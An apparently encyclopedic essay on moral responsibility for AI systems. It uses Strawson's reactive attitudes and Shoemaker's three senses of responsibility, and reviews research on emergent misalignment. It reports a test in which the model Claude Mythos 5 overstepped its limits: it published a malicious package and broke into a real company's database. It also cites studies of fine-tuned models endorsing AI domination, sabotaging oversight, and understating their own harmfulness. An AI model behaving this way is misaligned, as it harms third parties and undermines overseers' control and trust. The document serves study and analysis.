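# Whether AI systems with stable harmful dispositions can be held responsible

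## What does it mean to hold someone responsible?

Moral responsibility is the relation between a person and an act that makes it proper to praise or blame the person for it. Philosophers developed the idea for ordinary adults and then applied it to harder cases, such as small children, people with mental disorders and companies. Language models, AI systems that produce text and increasingly carry out computer tasks on their own, are a newer hard case. Some behave badly in similar ways across many situations, which in a person would look like a character flaw. Whether it makes sense to blame such a system or only to repair it is a question in moral philosophy, and the answer matters to courts and to the companies that build the models.

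The word "responsible" can raise many questions, as an incident from 2026 shows. Anthropic described it that September in an assessment of several security tests that had gone wrong. Its model Claude Mythos 5 had to break into a target machine and retrieve hidden information. The model was told it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. An outside firm, Irregular, had supplied the test environment, as Anthropic had explained in its first report in July. Mythos 5 needed a phone number to register an email address, so it tried to use credentials for payment services and looked for cryptocurrency to buy one. When that failed, it found a free disposable email service, opened an account on PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software, and published three versions of a malicious package. Fifteen systems installed the package. One of them leaked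 credentials, which the model used to get into a real security company's database.

The harm had several causes. Anthropic believes that nothing would have happened on a properly isolated network, so the open connection was one cause. The model's own persistence and the absence of the safeguards that come with Anthropic's released models were others. But causing harm is not enough to make something blameworthy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* distinguishes causal from moral responsibility, and so does everyday speech. People say a storm is responsible for a flooded cellar without resenting the storm. The candidates for moral responsibility here are the people who set up the test, the company that trained the model and, much more doubtfully, the model.

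Legal liability is a third matter. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, BP pleaded guilty to several counts of manslaughter and made more than $42 billion in criminal and civil payments. Yet Shoemaker (2019), in *Blameworthy but Unblamable*, finds it puzzling whether anyone can aim anger at BP itself, and he sets the court cases aside because he thinks they would confuse that question. Finally, someone has to put things right, and they need not be at fault. If a toddler throws a neighbour's phone into a pond, the parents will probably replace it, even if they were watching carefully. Much of what Anthropic did after the incidents was of this last kind. It notified the affected parties, tightened its monitoring and set new requirements for outside testers, and it would have had reason to do all of this whether or not anybody deserved blame.

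### Resentment, excuse and exemption

Modern work on moral responsibility owes a great deal to P. F. Strawson's *Freedom and Resentment* (1963), which he first gave as a lecture in May 1962. Strawson wanted to ease a dispute about determinism, roughly the view that earlier causes fix everything that happens. One side defended blame and punishment because they usefully regulate behaviour. The other replied that usefulness is the wrong kind of justification, because people must deserve blame, and they can deserve it only if they have a freedom that determinism rules out. Strawson thought both sides had overlooked how much people mind what others feel towards them. If a man treads on my hand in contempt, I will resent him in a way I wouldn't if he had done it by accident while trying to help me, even if it hurts just as much.

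Strawson called resentment, gratitude, forgiveness and hurt feelings *reactive attitudes*. They respond to the quality of another person's will, meaning the goodwill, ill will or indifference that an act expresses, and they rest on a demand that others show us a reasonable degree of regard. The same demand underlies the indignation a bystander feels when someone else is treated with contempt, and the guilt the wrongdoer feels if he comes to see what he did. For Strawson, holding people responsible consists largely in being open to these feelings. He thought the practice as a whole neither needed nor could have a justification from outside, though particular cases within it can always be corrected.

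Corrections come in two kinds, which later philosophers named excuses and exemptions. An *excuse* removes blame for one act without changing the person's standing as someone who can be held responsible. Examples are "He didn't know", "someone pushed him" and "it was the only way". Tollon (2022), in *Responsibility gaps and the reactive attitudes*, describes an airline passenger whose neighbour spills a drink on her. Resentment is appropriate if the neighbour caught her eye, smirked and poured, but not if turbulence tipped the cup. Turbulence excuses only the spill, so she could still resent the neighbour for something else.

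An *exemption* means that the agent is not open to blame at all. "He's only a child" is the usual example. When a three-year-old bites his sister, his parents may send him to his room, but they do it to teach him, and few would say that he deserves it in the way an adult might. Strawson thought we tend to take what he called the *objective attitude* towards such people, treating them as people to manage, cure, train or guard against. This attitude leaves room for fear, pity and even some kinds of love, but it excludes resentment, gratitude and forgiveness. Strawson remarked that we can fight such a person but not quarrel with him. He added that we can also look at normal adults this way for a while, out of curiosity or as a relief from the strain of dealing with them. So taking the objective attitude towards someone does not prove that they are exempt.

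Anthropic's two accounts of the Mythos 5 incident differ over a plea of the first kind, "he didn't know". In July the company thought the model had attacked real systems because it took them for part of a simulation. By September researchers had tested this by restarting the model from points in the middle of the transcript with the evidence edited. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more willing to acknowledge possible harm but did not meaningfully change what it did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of the model, shown the same outputs without the preceding history, were much more likely to read them as signs of a real system. In a human being this would badly weaken the excuse, since ignorance counts for less when someone has explained away the warnings and would probably have gone ahead anyway. But it doesn't settle whether the model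 is exempt, because excuses matter only for agents who can be blamed at all. Whether resentment of a machine can ever be fitting needs a separate argument.

### Three senses of responsibility

Strawson wrote as if quality of will alone settled every case. Gary Watson's "Two Faces of Responsibility" (1996) distinguished two senses of responsibility. In the first, *attributability*, a person is responsible for an action that expresses who she is and where she stands on questions of value, as Levy summarises it in *The Good, the Bad and the Blameworthy*. In the second, *accountability*, she is responsible for an action if others can fairly impose sanctions on her for it.

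Watson appeals to fairness to distinguish holding people accountable from judging their conduct. The Fourth Heaven's *Graduate 108* (2008), a philosophy student's notes on Watson's paper, quotes the main steps of the argument. To hold someone accountable is to make a demand and back it with sanctions. It is unfair to sanction people who had no reasonable opportunity to avoid it, so accountability requires some control over what one does. Judging a man's conduct to be shabby imposes nothing on him, so it doesn't raise the same question of fairness, and lack of control matters only where it shows that the conduct was not really his. For example, if a brutal childhood made a man brutal, we can say the brutality is his and still hesitate over whether to make him suffer for it.

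David Shoemaker added a third sense, *answerability*, which means that one can properly ask the agent for its reasons. In *Responsibility From the Margins* (2015), he developed the three-part scheme by considering people towards whom others feel ambivalent, including people with dementia, depression or autism, for whom some responses seem right and others wrong. He ties each sense to a different capacity and a different family of emotions.

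| Sense | What it assesses | Capacity it needs | Responses that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributability | Character | Caring about things, or having commitments | Admiration, disdain |
| Answerability | Judgement | Weighing reasons for and against | Approval, disapproval; in oneself, pride and regret |
| Accountability | Regard for others | Empathy with what matters to them | Gratitude, anger |

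Answerability, the middle row, is the least familiar. An answerable agent must be able to say what attracted it to an action and also why it did the action instead of not doing it. Talbert (2016), reviewing *Responsibility from the Margins*, explains that only someone who can appreciate the reasons against the action can address the second question.

Shoemaker's discussion of mild intellectual disability shows how one person can be responsible in some senses and not in others. Imagine a woman with such a disability who reads a housemate's private letter aloud to make the others laugh. She has character traits like anyone else, and if she did it out of spite, people can fairly think less of her for it. But weighing a joke against someone's privacy may require abstract comparisons that are too hard for her, and then there is little point in criticising her reasoning. She may still have no difficulty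 with empathy. The housemate can be angry and want her to feel what she has done, because she can feel it. So she is responsible in the first and third senses but not in the second.

Shoemaker divides the responsibility of companies differently. A company can weigh reasons, make decisions and change its policy, so it is answerable, and people can protest against what it does and expect a response. But in his view it cannot feel the suffering it causes, and anger demands that kind of acknowledgement. This is why fury at BP seemed to have no proper target. The example shows that an agent can be a proper object of one kind of blame without being human or open to every kind.

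Some critics of this scheme hold that attributability is the only kind of responsibility. *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* (Altehenger, Menges and Schulte, 2024) names Angela Smith and Matthew Talbert among them. Talbert also doubts that anger always seeks acknowledgement, because people are angry at the dead, who can't acknowledge anything, and at committed torturers and Mafiosi whom they don't expect to have a change of heart. Shoemaker might answer that the Mafioso still has a dormant capacity for empathy. The dead are harder for him to explain, and if Talbert is right about them, at least one sort of angry blame requires less than the table suggests. The three terms are still worth keeping apart, because the capacities in the table differ from one another and a language model might have one and lack the rest.

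### How a language model is made

A language model is a very large network of adjustable numbers, called weights, that takes in text and gives a probability for each possible next piece of text. In *pre-training*, developers run it on an enormous collection of writing and gradually adjust the weights so that the text that actually came next becomes more probable. The resulting model can continue almost any document but is not yet a dependable assistant. *Fine-tuning* trains the model further on a smaller set of examples, typically conversations in which an assistant answers well. In *reinforcement learning*, the model attempts tasks, a person or a program scores the attempts, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers choose the examples and the scoring, but they do not write the resulting tendencies as rules and may be unable to trace a tendency to its source.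 Anthropic looked for the origin of Mythos 5's slanted reasoning about whether its surroundings were real and found no single root cause, although adding training tasks aimed at good conduct reduced such reasoning.

Pre-training text comes from many writers and fictional characters, and a network can more easily predict what one of them will write next if it represents what that speaker is like. A *persona* is a character, with traits and aims, that a model represents and can enact. The helpful assistant that users meet under a name like Claude is one persona. Later stages of training make it the default, but instructions or further training can lead the model to enact others. A company usually runs many copies of a model at once, which share weights but normally not memories. A name like "Mythos 5" can therefore mean the weights, the persona or one particular run, and it is not obvious which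 of these a person who blames Mythos 5 is blaming. A trait that training has put into the weights will tend to appear in all the copies. Even fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples can make a model behave worse in general, an effect called emergent misalignment.

### One act and a pattern of acts

We judge people's character by patterns in their behaviour. If a man shouts at a waiter on the day of his mother's funeral, his friends will probably say that he wasn't himself. Strawson took that phrase seriously: we resent the man less because, in a sense, the act was done by a man he is not. But the excuse works only because his friends know what he is like on other days. If he shouted at waiters every week, the excuse would fail and it would be fair to call him rude. A single act can still justify anger. In Shoemaker's account, someone who acts on a whim may show a lack of regard for another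 person and deserve resentment for it, even though the act reveals nothing about their character and so isn't enough to call them callous.

Researchers can gather evidence about a model by returning it to the same moment and letting it act again, which nobody can do with the man in the restaurant. In another of Anthropic's incidents, an internal research model broke into outside systems, realised they were real and stopped. Taken alone, the transcript might seem to show that the model's conscience eventually stopped it. But when researchers re-ran it, the model carried on with the attack in most of the runs. In a reconstruction of a misconfigured test, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models. Tendencies like these need a different explanation from a one-off error, which may be due to something as simple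 as an open network connection.

Attributability requires that an act express something about the agent. A stable disposition makes this easier to claim, and makes it harder to explain the harm by circumstances alone. It also raises one of the pleas Strawson describes, that the agent was himself but is warped. The same disposition can count as evidence of bad character or as a reason to treat the agent rather than blame it, depending on what sort of agent has it.

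## Do language models have stable harmful dispositions?

A disposition is a tendency to behave in a certain way across a range of situations, including ones that have not arisen. A glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it. Human dispositions are less consistent. A bad-tempered man doesn't shout at everyone, but he shouts more than most people, and his friends can roughly predict when.

Four tests help to decide whether a language model has something like a stable disposition. The behaviour should appear in situations that have little in common (breadth) and recur when the same situation comes up again (persistence). It should also survive changes in wording that don't change the meaning. If a man were rude only to people who said "good afternoon" instead of "hello", we would call it a strange quirk rather than bad temper. Finally, the behaviour should resist correction, though this has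 more to do with how entrenched a disposition is than with whether it exists. If one stern talk cured a man of cruelty, he would still have been cruel before it, but the cruelty would seem a less settled part of him.

Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which researchers used fine-tuning to give a model harmful tendencies. These experiments show that a model can acquire such tendencies, but there is much less evidence about the models that companies release.

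### Emergent misalignment

*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) reports that training a model to write insecure code can also make it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, an effect the team first reported in February 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for programming help, each answered with code that contained a security hole and no warning. The resulting model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. Its answers to questions unrelated to programming included claims that AIs should enslave humans, praise for Nazi ideology and blatantly illegal advice. On a set of open questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, 20% of its answers were misaligned, meaning that a second language model scored them as seriously harmful. None of the original GPT-4o's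 answers were. With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate rose to about 50%.

Three comparisons rule out simple explanations. A model fine-tuned on secure code did not become broadly misaligned, so training on code was not enough to cause the change. Loss of safety training does not explain it either, because the insecure-code models usually still refused openly harmful requests, and models fine-tuned to comply with such requests did so without becoming broadly misaligned. In the third comparison, a model was fine-tuned on the same insecure code, but the user had asked for it, for instance to teach a class, and there was little broad misalignment. Betley and colleagues suggest that the result depends on the intention the assistant appears to have. The assistant is being helpful when it gives flawed code to a teacher who wants an example, but not when it slips the code to someone who will put it on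 a website.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025), a paper from OpenAI, found that training on subjects other than code can also cause broad misalignment. The researchers generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics, and fine-tuned GPT-4o on either correct or incorrect answers. Incorrect answers in any of the fields led to broad misalignment, and correct ones did not. For example, a model trained on bad advice about cars suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than cartoonishly wrong ones. The effect also appeared when the researchers used reinforcement learning to reward o3-mini for wrong answers. In that experiment the model had no malicious author's text to copy, so imitation is a less likely explanation.

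These first studies used few test questions. Betley and colleagues used eight in their main experiment, and Wang and colleagues used 44 in theirs. Later studies used more. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested three models trained on bad medical, financial and sports advice. It used 168 questions from outside the training field and sampled eight answers to each. Between 27% and 35% of the answers were misaligned. The largest test so far is EMERGE, a benchmark of 3,202 items covering eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination, flattery and hostility to humans. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues ran it on eight models, using thirteen harmful training datasets. They left out any item from the same field as the training data, and compared nearly every harmful dataset with a harmless version built on the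 same prompts. The harmless versions had almost no effect.

So the behaviour passes the test of breadth. But Domingues and colleagues also found that two models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could misbehave in very different ways. Two models that are both "20% misaligned" don't necessarily have the same character, just as a liar and a bully may be equally bad in different ways.

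### One character or several?

The most popular explanation for the breadth of this misalignment is that fine-tuning brings out a bad persona. Wang and colleagues looked for this persona inside the network using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into many separate patterns, called features. Each feature tends to be active on some recognisable kind of text. Out of 2.1 million features, they picked the thousand or so whose activity had risen most after the harmful fine-tuning. They then strengthened or weakened these one at a time while the model was running, a technique called steering, and kept the ten that most influenced misalignment.

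The strongest of the ten features is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, and Wang and colleagues named it the "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it made the ordinary GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models behave better. Their explanation is that some of the personas a model learns in pre-training are villains, and that training on bad advice strengthens a villain persona because villains are more likely to give such advice. The villain's other behaviour then becomes more likely too. (The persona selection model, a more general theory, treats all later training as a choice among characters learned earlier.) The written reasoning of some o3-mini models included mentions of a "bad boy persona".

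Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open-weight models, which anyone can download and study. In Google's Gemma 3, strengthening a single feature produced 62% misaligned answers, while no fine-tuning in the study produced more than 35%. When they searched a million web documents for the texts that activated such features most, they found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful power. Fine-tuning on these stories did not reliably misalign the models, but fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs that a language model had written from the same material had a clear effect. Perhaps text about villains misaligns a model only when training puts the villain in the assistant's place. Vetter and colleagues leave open whether the question-and-answer format or the machine-written phrasing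 makes the difference.

In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) make a more direct case for character. They instructed a model to be evil and had it answer ordinary questions about health, careers and cars. Two smaller models fine-tuned on these answers became much more misaligned than the same models fine-tuned on merely incorrect answers. Fine-tuning on the incorrect answers also lowered the models' scores on a test of general knowledge, while fine-tuning on the evil answers did not. Su and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning can change a stable tendency behind many different answers, and that misalignment is more than a collection of learned mistakes.

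The result about general knowledge is useful because it shows that a model can become malicious and still keep its general knowledge. The comparison between the two kinds of training is less convincing. The models trained on incorrect advice showed almost no misalignment, although Wang and colleagues had found plenty in GPT-4o after training it on similar data, so the baseline may have been unusually weak. Training on evil answers also teaches malice fairly directly. When Su and colleagues tested the models in new fields, the evil trait carried over less strongly than the other two traits they had tried, flattery and confidently making things up.

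Two findings count against the idea that these models share a single harmful persona. Wang and colleagues noticed that models trained on insecure code tended to talk about control and invading privacy, while models trained on bad advice tended to give users more bad advice. The three strongest features that Vetter and colleagues found in Gemma 2 produced three different kinds of bad answer: megalomania, moralising about the sexes, and speeches to rouse the masses.

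Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, go further and reject the idea of an evil persona. They argue that the model generalises from its training data in the usual way, and that one can predict which prompts will draw harmful answers. Before any harmful training, they ran the model on the training prompts and on 822 test prompts, and measured how far each test prompt lay from the average training prompt in the network's internal activity. They then fine-tuned the model on the harmful data and scored its answers to the test prompts. The answers tended to be more harmful the closer the prompt had been to the training average. Over twelve combinations of model and dataset, the correlation between distance and harm averaged −0.73, where −1 would mean that the two always moved in opposite directions and 0 that they were unrelated. The models showed almost no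 such pattern before the fine-tuning.

Models told to act evil did not show the same pattern, though they should have if the fine-tuned models had simply become evil characters. In four models given an evil instruction, the average correlation was only −0.08, although their answers were more harmful overall. Li and colleagues also found a pattern of internal activity that went with misalignment in a model trained on bad medical advice. Removing it cut that model's misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%. Removing the equivalent pattern from an insecure-code model raised that model's misaligned answers to 15%, which is hard to explain if both models had become the same evil character.

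The figure of −0.73 somewhat overstates how predictable a single answer would be, because it comes from averages over groups of prompts and from the layer of the network where the link was strongest. More importantly, something can have a predictable origin and still be a disposition. A woman who was bitten by an Alsatian may be terrified of large dogs, uneasy with small ones and fond of cats. Her fear comes from the bite and is weaker the less an animal resembles the Alsatian, but it is still a fear of dogs. Li and colleagues do show that these dispositions are strongest in cases close to their origin and weaker further away, and that "evil" is too general a name for them.

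### Repeated trials and changed wording

A language model normally picks each next piece of text partly at random, so it can answer the same question differently each time. A misalignment rate of 20% means that four answers in five were acceptable. This does not by itself rule out a stable harmful disposition, since most human faults also show only some of the time. Researchers measured the rates by asking each question many times, and the rates stay well above those of the original models, which are usually at or near zero, so the raised probability of harm is persistent.

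It is less clear whether the same character appears each time. In an earlier experiment by Betley and others, a model fine-tuned on harmless facts that matched Hitler's biography seemed to take on Hitler's identity and gave his name when asked for its own. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) found that the model was just as likely to answer "Hitler" when the user asked "Who am I?". The model apparently brought up Hitler and the Nazis whatever the context, which Hitler would not have done.

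Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, suspect that harmful fine-tuning damages a model's general ability to represent characters. They had four models answer a 30-item questionnaire about moral values ten times as each of 100 people. After the models were trained on insecure code, their answers moved toward the ends of the 0-to-5 scale. GPT-4o's share of extreme answers rose from 19% to 73%. The models' answers also became less repeatable, by an average of 75% on Costa and Vicente's measure. GPT-4o's ratings differed by at least four points across repetitions for 109 of the 3,000 combinations of person and question, compared with none before fine-tuning.

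But training on secure code also cut repeatability by 60%, so most of the loss seems to come from fine-tuning of any kind. The extreme answers are better evidence of damage beyond the effect of fine-tuning itself, because training on secure code produced fewer of them (48% for GPT-4o). Even so, the experiment measures how well a model can play other people, and a model may lose some of that ability and still have a consistent character of its own.

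Changes in wording are a bigger problem for the claim that models have stable harmful dispositions. Li and colleagues added one or a few random scraps of text to the end of the eight standard questions, in 200 variations that left the meaning unchanged, and sampled 30 answers to each. They scored harmfulness from 0 to 100, and the average score for a question varied by 51 to 74 points, depending on the model. Distance from the training data did not predict which scraps would change the scores, but a more complex measure did so moderately well. It is hard to say what disposition a model has when irrelevant text changes its answers this much.

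Some of the cues make more sense because they resemble the training data. Betley and colleagues noticed that their models misbehaved more when they had to answer in the form of code, which resembled their training. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) followed this up by fine-tuning GPT-4o on recipes. 20% of the recipes were for fish and contained poison, and the rest were harmless and contained no fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to the usual questions. But when they changed a user's complaint about being bored on a road trip to one about being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned.

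Training on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations produced larger numbers. Even when insecure code made up 90% of the mixture, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of ordinary questions, but the rate was 25% when it was told to write its answer inside a code template. Prompts that resembled the training data also exposed a weakness in one of the original comparisons. GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code for teaching purposes seemed aligned on ordinary questions, but 7.1% of their answers were misaligned when the question came with a note about preparing materials for a class.

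Changing a road trip to a fishing trip changes the subject, so strictly it bears on the behaviour's breadth. A code template or random text changes almost nothing about what the user wants, and the behaviour fails the test in those cases. The tendency survives some rewordings, but an accurate description of it would have to mention details that would be irrelevant to a person's character.

### Models' ratings of their own harmfulness

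People with a settled character usually have some idea of what they are like. If a misaligned model's description of itself matched its behavior, that would be some evidence that a single character underlies both. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff tested this on three sizes of GPT-4.1 in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026). They fine-tuned the models on wrong answers to trivia questions or on insecure code, then on correct versions of the same material. At each stage they scored the models' answers to 320 provocative prompts and asked the models to rate themselves as, for example, good or evil, harmless or harmful.

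| Average over three model sizes (0 = harmless, 1 = harmful) | Scored harmfulness | Self-rating |
|---|---|---|
| After wrong trivia | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| After correct trivia | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| After insecure code | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| After secure code | 0.24 | 0.23 |

Before any of this training, the average scores were 0.07 for harmfulness and 0.04 for the self-rating. Across fifteen versions of the models, the two measures had a correlation of 0.79. The harmfulness scores are high partly because Vaugrante and colleagues kept only the worst of ten answers to each prompt. After retraining, the trivia models rated themselves as nearly harmless, but their worst answers were still much worse than they were originally, so the self-ratings made the correction look more successful than it was.

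In a different model, self-description did not always match behaviour. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, fine-tuned Qwen 2.5, an open-weight model from Alibaba, on six kinds of bad data and asked each version whether a description of an aligned AI or a misaligned AI fitted it better. The versions trained on bad medical, financial and sports advice picked the misaligned AI at least 96% of the time. Those trained on insecure code, bad security advice and bad legal advice picked the aligned AI every time, yet in ten tries at each test question they gave at least one harmful answer to between 65% and 97% of the questions. When shown one of its own answers next to a substitute, the insecure-code version recognised 97% of its harmless answers but only 14% of its harmful ones.

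The two papers disagree less than they seem to. When Weckauff and colleagues asked models to rate themselves instead of making a choice, even the models that called themselves aligned scored between 0.28 and 0.41, up from 0.04. The insecure-code versions of GPT-4.1 gave themselves similar ratings. A model that rates itself a third of the way towards evil may well call itself aligned whenever it has to choose.

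It is uncertain how much this tells us about character. Weckauff and colleagues point out that a model playing a villain would call itself a villain even without access to its own workings, so agreement between what a model says about itself and how it acts may be better evidence of a consistent role than of self-knowledge. Disagreement is evidence against a consistent role but only weak evidence against a harmful disposition, since many cruel people believe they are kind.

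### Correction by retraining

Misalignment of this kind can be easy to reverse, easier than almost any human vice. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code and trained it further on secure code. After 35 steps, or about 120 examples, its misalignment score had fallen to 0.1%. Training it instead on correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, lowered the score to 0.5% in the same number of steps.

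On a broader set of tests, however, some kinds of bad behaviour had still not returned to their original level after 180 steps. The model trained on good health advice also wrote more insecure code than the one trained on secure code. Wang and colleagues think that good examples from another field may mainly stop the misbehaviour from spreading and leave the original habit in place. They say their result applies to this type of misalignment and not to all bad behaviour.

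Other researchers have had more trouble reversing misalignment. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained a Qwen model alternately on risky and safe financial advice. About 40 safe examples seemed at first to reverse the misalignment and to protect the model against another round of bad training. Then the researchers noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they made the lengths similar, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and they could misalign the recovered model again. Vaugrante and colleagues retrained versions of GPT-4.1 on correct trivia, which lowered the full-size model's score on their harmfulness scale from 0.80 to 0.18 but worked less well on the smaller versions.

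The kind of correction also matters. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) tried a narrow form of corrective fine-tuning on another Qwen model. It reduced the misalignment caused by training on risky financial advice but had no effect on the misalignment caused by training on bad medical advice. The proposed explanation is that this kind of correction restores an ability that the harmful data had damaged. The medical data had improved that ability, so there was nothing to restore.

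Finally, a correction can work on ordinary questions but leave some misaligned behaviour that other prompts bring out. Dubiński and colleagues retrained an insecure-code GPT-4o on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation, far more than Wang and colleagues had used. The model then gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but the rate was about ten times higher with the code template, though still only 0.41%. They found a similar pattern after inoculation prompting, which presents the bad behaviour as acceptable during training so that it will spread less. Overall, these dispositions resist correction only weakly. Retraining usually reduces them a good deal, though sometimes it only makes them harder to find.

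### Laboratory models and released models

In nearly all of these experiments, researchers trained the model on harmful data and then tested it for harmful behavior. Without that training, the same models gave few or no misaligned answers. Betley and colleagues also caution that their tests may not predict how much damage a model could do in practice. These results don't show that the assistants people use every day have hidden harmful dispositions.

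Some evidence comes from models trained in ways closer to ordinary development. Wang and colleagues found that a model trained to cheat on real coding problems did not become broadly misaligned, though it did become more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight. An internal OpenAI version of GPT-4o without the usual safety training sometimes recommended suicide to vulnerable users who had not raised the subject. This fault was serious and unplanned, but confined to a few areas. Among released models, Claude Mythos 5 provides stronger evidence of persistence, because its reckless behaviour in hacking tests recurred in most re-runs, but these tests don't show whether the behaviour extends to other kinds of task.

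Clean results on standard tests are only moderately reassuring. Developers train on huge mixtures of data in which a few bad examples may sit among many good ones, and Dubiński and colleagues warn that such training can hide misalignment unless a certain cue is present. They mention a case that MacDiarmid and colleagues found in 2025, in which a model kept misbehaving in some contexts after further training to behave well.

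The laboratory models clearly pass the test of breadth. They pass the test of persistence if it requires only a raised probability of harm, but not if it requires a recognisable character that appears every time. They fail the test of wording and mostly do poorly on the test of correction. For released models, there is good evidence only of persistence, and only in particular tasks. The laboratory models can fairly be described as tending to give harmful answers, especially to questions that resemble their training, and this attributes more to them than a one-off error would. Calling them malicious would attribute much more to them, because we expect a malicious person to stay malicious despite small changes in a question's wording, such as a few stray characters at the end.

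## Can resentment be a fitting response to an AI?

Someone whose coding assistant deletes a week of their work and then reports success will probably be angry with it. This doesn't settle whether the anger does any good, or whether it is *fitting*, meaning correct about its object. An emotion can be useful without being fitting. A boy's terror of grass snakes is not fitting, because they are harmless, but it may keep him out of a meadow that also has venomous adders in it. Similarly, shouting at software might relieve someone's feelings, or embarrass a company into fixing it, even if the software is the wrong thing to resent.

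Not all anger is resentment. Tollon gives the example of a phone that fails just as he is about to buy discounted running shoes. His annoyance is reasonable because the phone got in his way. What he calls agential anger also seeks retribution, which makes no sense with a phone. *Rage Against the Machine* (2023), on the Blog of the APA (American Philosophical Association), questions whether people who rage at software are always really angry with the company that made it, and whether anger at the machine itself is always irrational. Whether anger at the machine is irrational depends on what resentment requires of its object.

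### Resentment as a demand

Strawson connected resentment with a demand for regard. In "Responsibility and the Limits of Evil" (1987), Gary Watson pointed out that a demand makes sense only if the other person can understand it. Resentment is the beginning of a communication, even if nobody voices it, which explains why we exempt small children, who can't yet understand it.

Stephen Darwall develops the idea in *The Second-Person Standpoint* (2006) with the example of a man standing on your foot. You might get him to move by making him see that your pain is bad, which would be a reason for anyone to help end it. Or you might tell him to get off because it is your foot and he has no right to stand on it. This demand is a claim on him in particular. It assumes that he can recognise your authority to make it and hold himself to it, whereas a dog may move when you yelp without accepting any claim.

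In *Conversation and Responsibility* (2012), Michael McKenna compares blame to a conversation. The wrongdoer's act opens the conversation by showing how he regards the victim, who replies with resentment. The wrongdoer can then explain himself, apologise or argue back.

Together, these ideas give an argument against resenting machines. To resent someone is to demand that they show regard, and that they answer for it if they don't. Only someone who can understand the demand and answer for themselves is a proper target for it. If a machine can do neither, resenting it is a mistake. People do resent the dead, but the dead could have understood the demand when they acted, unlike a machine that never had that ability.

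The argument is harder to apply to language models than to phones. If a user complains that a model's advice was cruel, the model will usually identify the cruel sentence, explain why it would hurt, apologise and offer a kinder version. If the complaint is unfair, it may defend itself. Outwardly, this exchange contains every stage of McKenna's conversation, which few three-year-olds could complete.

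But an apology normally commits the person who makes it to acting differently. If a friend apologises for being late and is late the next three times, the apology meant little. A model's apology usually has no effect beyond the conversation, because its weights stay the same and the next conversation may begin with no memory of this one. It also isn't clear who is apologising. A fresh copy of Mythos 5 might express regret when shown the log of the model's attack on a security company, but this would be rather like a man apologising for something his twin did. Chatbots have also often apologised for correct answers because a user objected, so an apology is weak evidence that a model has recognised a wrong.

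Engineers might fix some of these faults, for instance by giving models better memories. Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, thinks that even then only the people in a conversation with a language model would decide whether its output is correct, and only they would be accountable for what comes of it. Making a commitment means occupying a position among others who can challenge you, sanction you and stop taking your word. No behaviour can prove that a system occupies such a position, however capable it is. On this view, a fine-tuned model that accurately describes its own bad tendencies has only produced a reliable report.

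Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give an artificial system this kind of standing. That weakens his argument as a case against resentment. If standing depends on a human practice, people could extend the practice. They would need to know whether they had good reason to, and the system's current lack of standing wouldn't justify refusing.

### Machines on Strawson's account

Smith and Vickers (2021), in *Statistically responsible artificial intelligences*, argue that machines should be held responsible on the same terms as people, with no separate kind of responsibility for AI, because any responsible machine would be joining a moral community that already has its rules. They take from the philosopher Pamela Hieronymi the idea that the ordinary abilities of a community's members set the standard for belonging to it. Most people can feel resentment, recognise it in others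 as a demand for better treatment, and respond to it. Anyone who lacks one of these abilities is exempt from responsibility. On their view, an AI would be responsible if people were disposed to resent it and it really had these abilities.

Smith and Vickers distinguish two kinds of AI. A *weak* AI may behave exactly like a person but has no inner life or will, while a *strong* AI both behaves like a person and has an inner life. They conclude that weak AI is never responsible, even if it responds convincingly to someone's rage, because it has no will that could be good or bad. Resenting it would be like resenting the coffee table you just banged your knee on. Any ill will its actions express might belong to its creator or come from its human-made training data. A strong AI with the right emotions would be responsible, since being made of code is not a morally important difference.

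If weak AI by definition has no will, it can't show ill will, so the difficult question is whether a particular model is weak. Smith and Vickers borrow a rule from octopus research, which is to credit the animal with a human-like capacity only when nothing else can explain its behaviour. The rule is sensible for octopuses, which can't have learned to protect an injured arm by reading about pain. But a language model could hardly ever pass the test by talking. Developers train language models on vast numbers of human apologies and angry letters, so imitation will always be another possible explanation for any remorse a model expresses. Even a model that did have feelings would fail. Better evidence would have to come from something other than conversation, perhaps from the network's internal workings.

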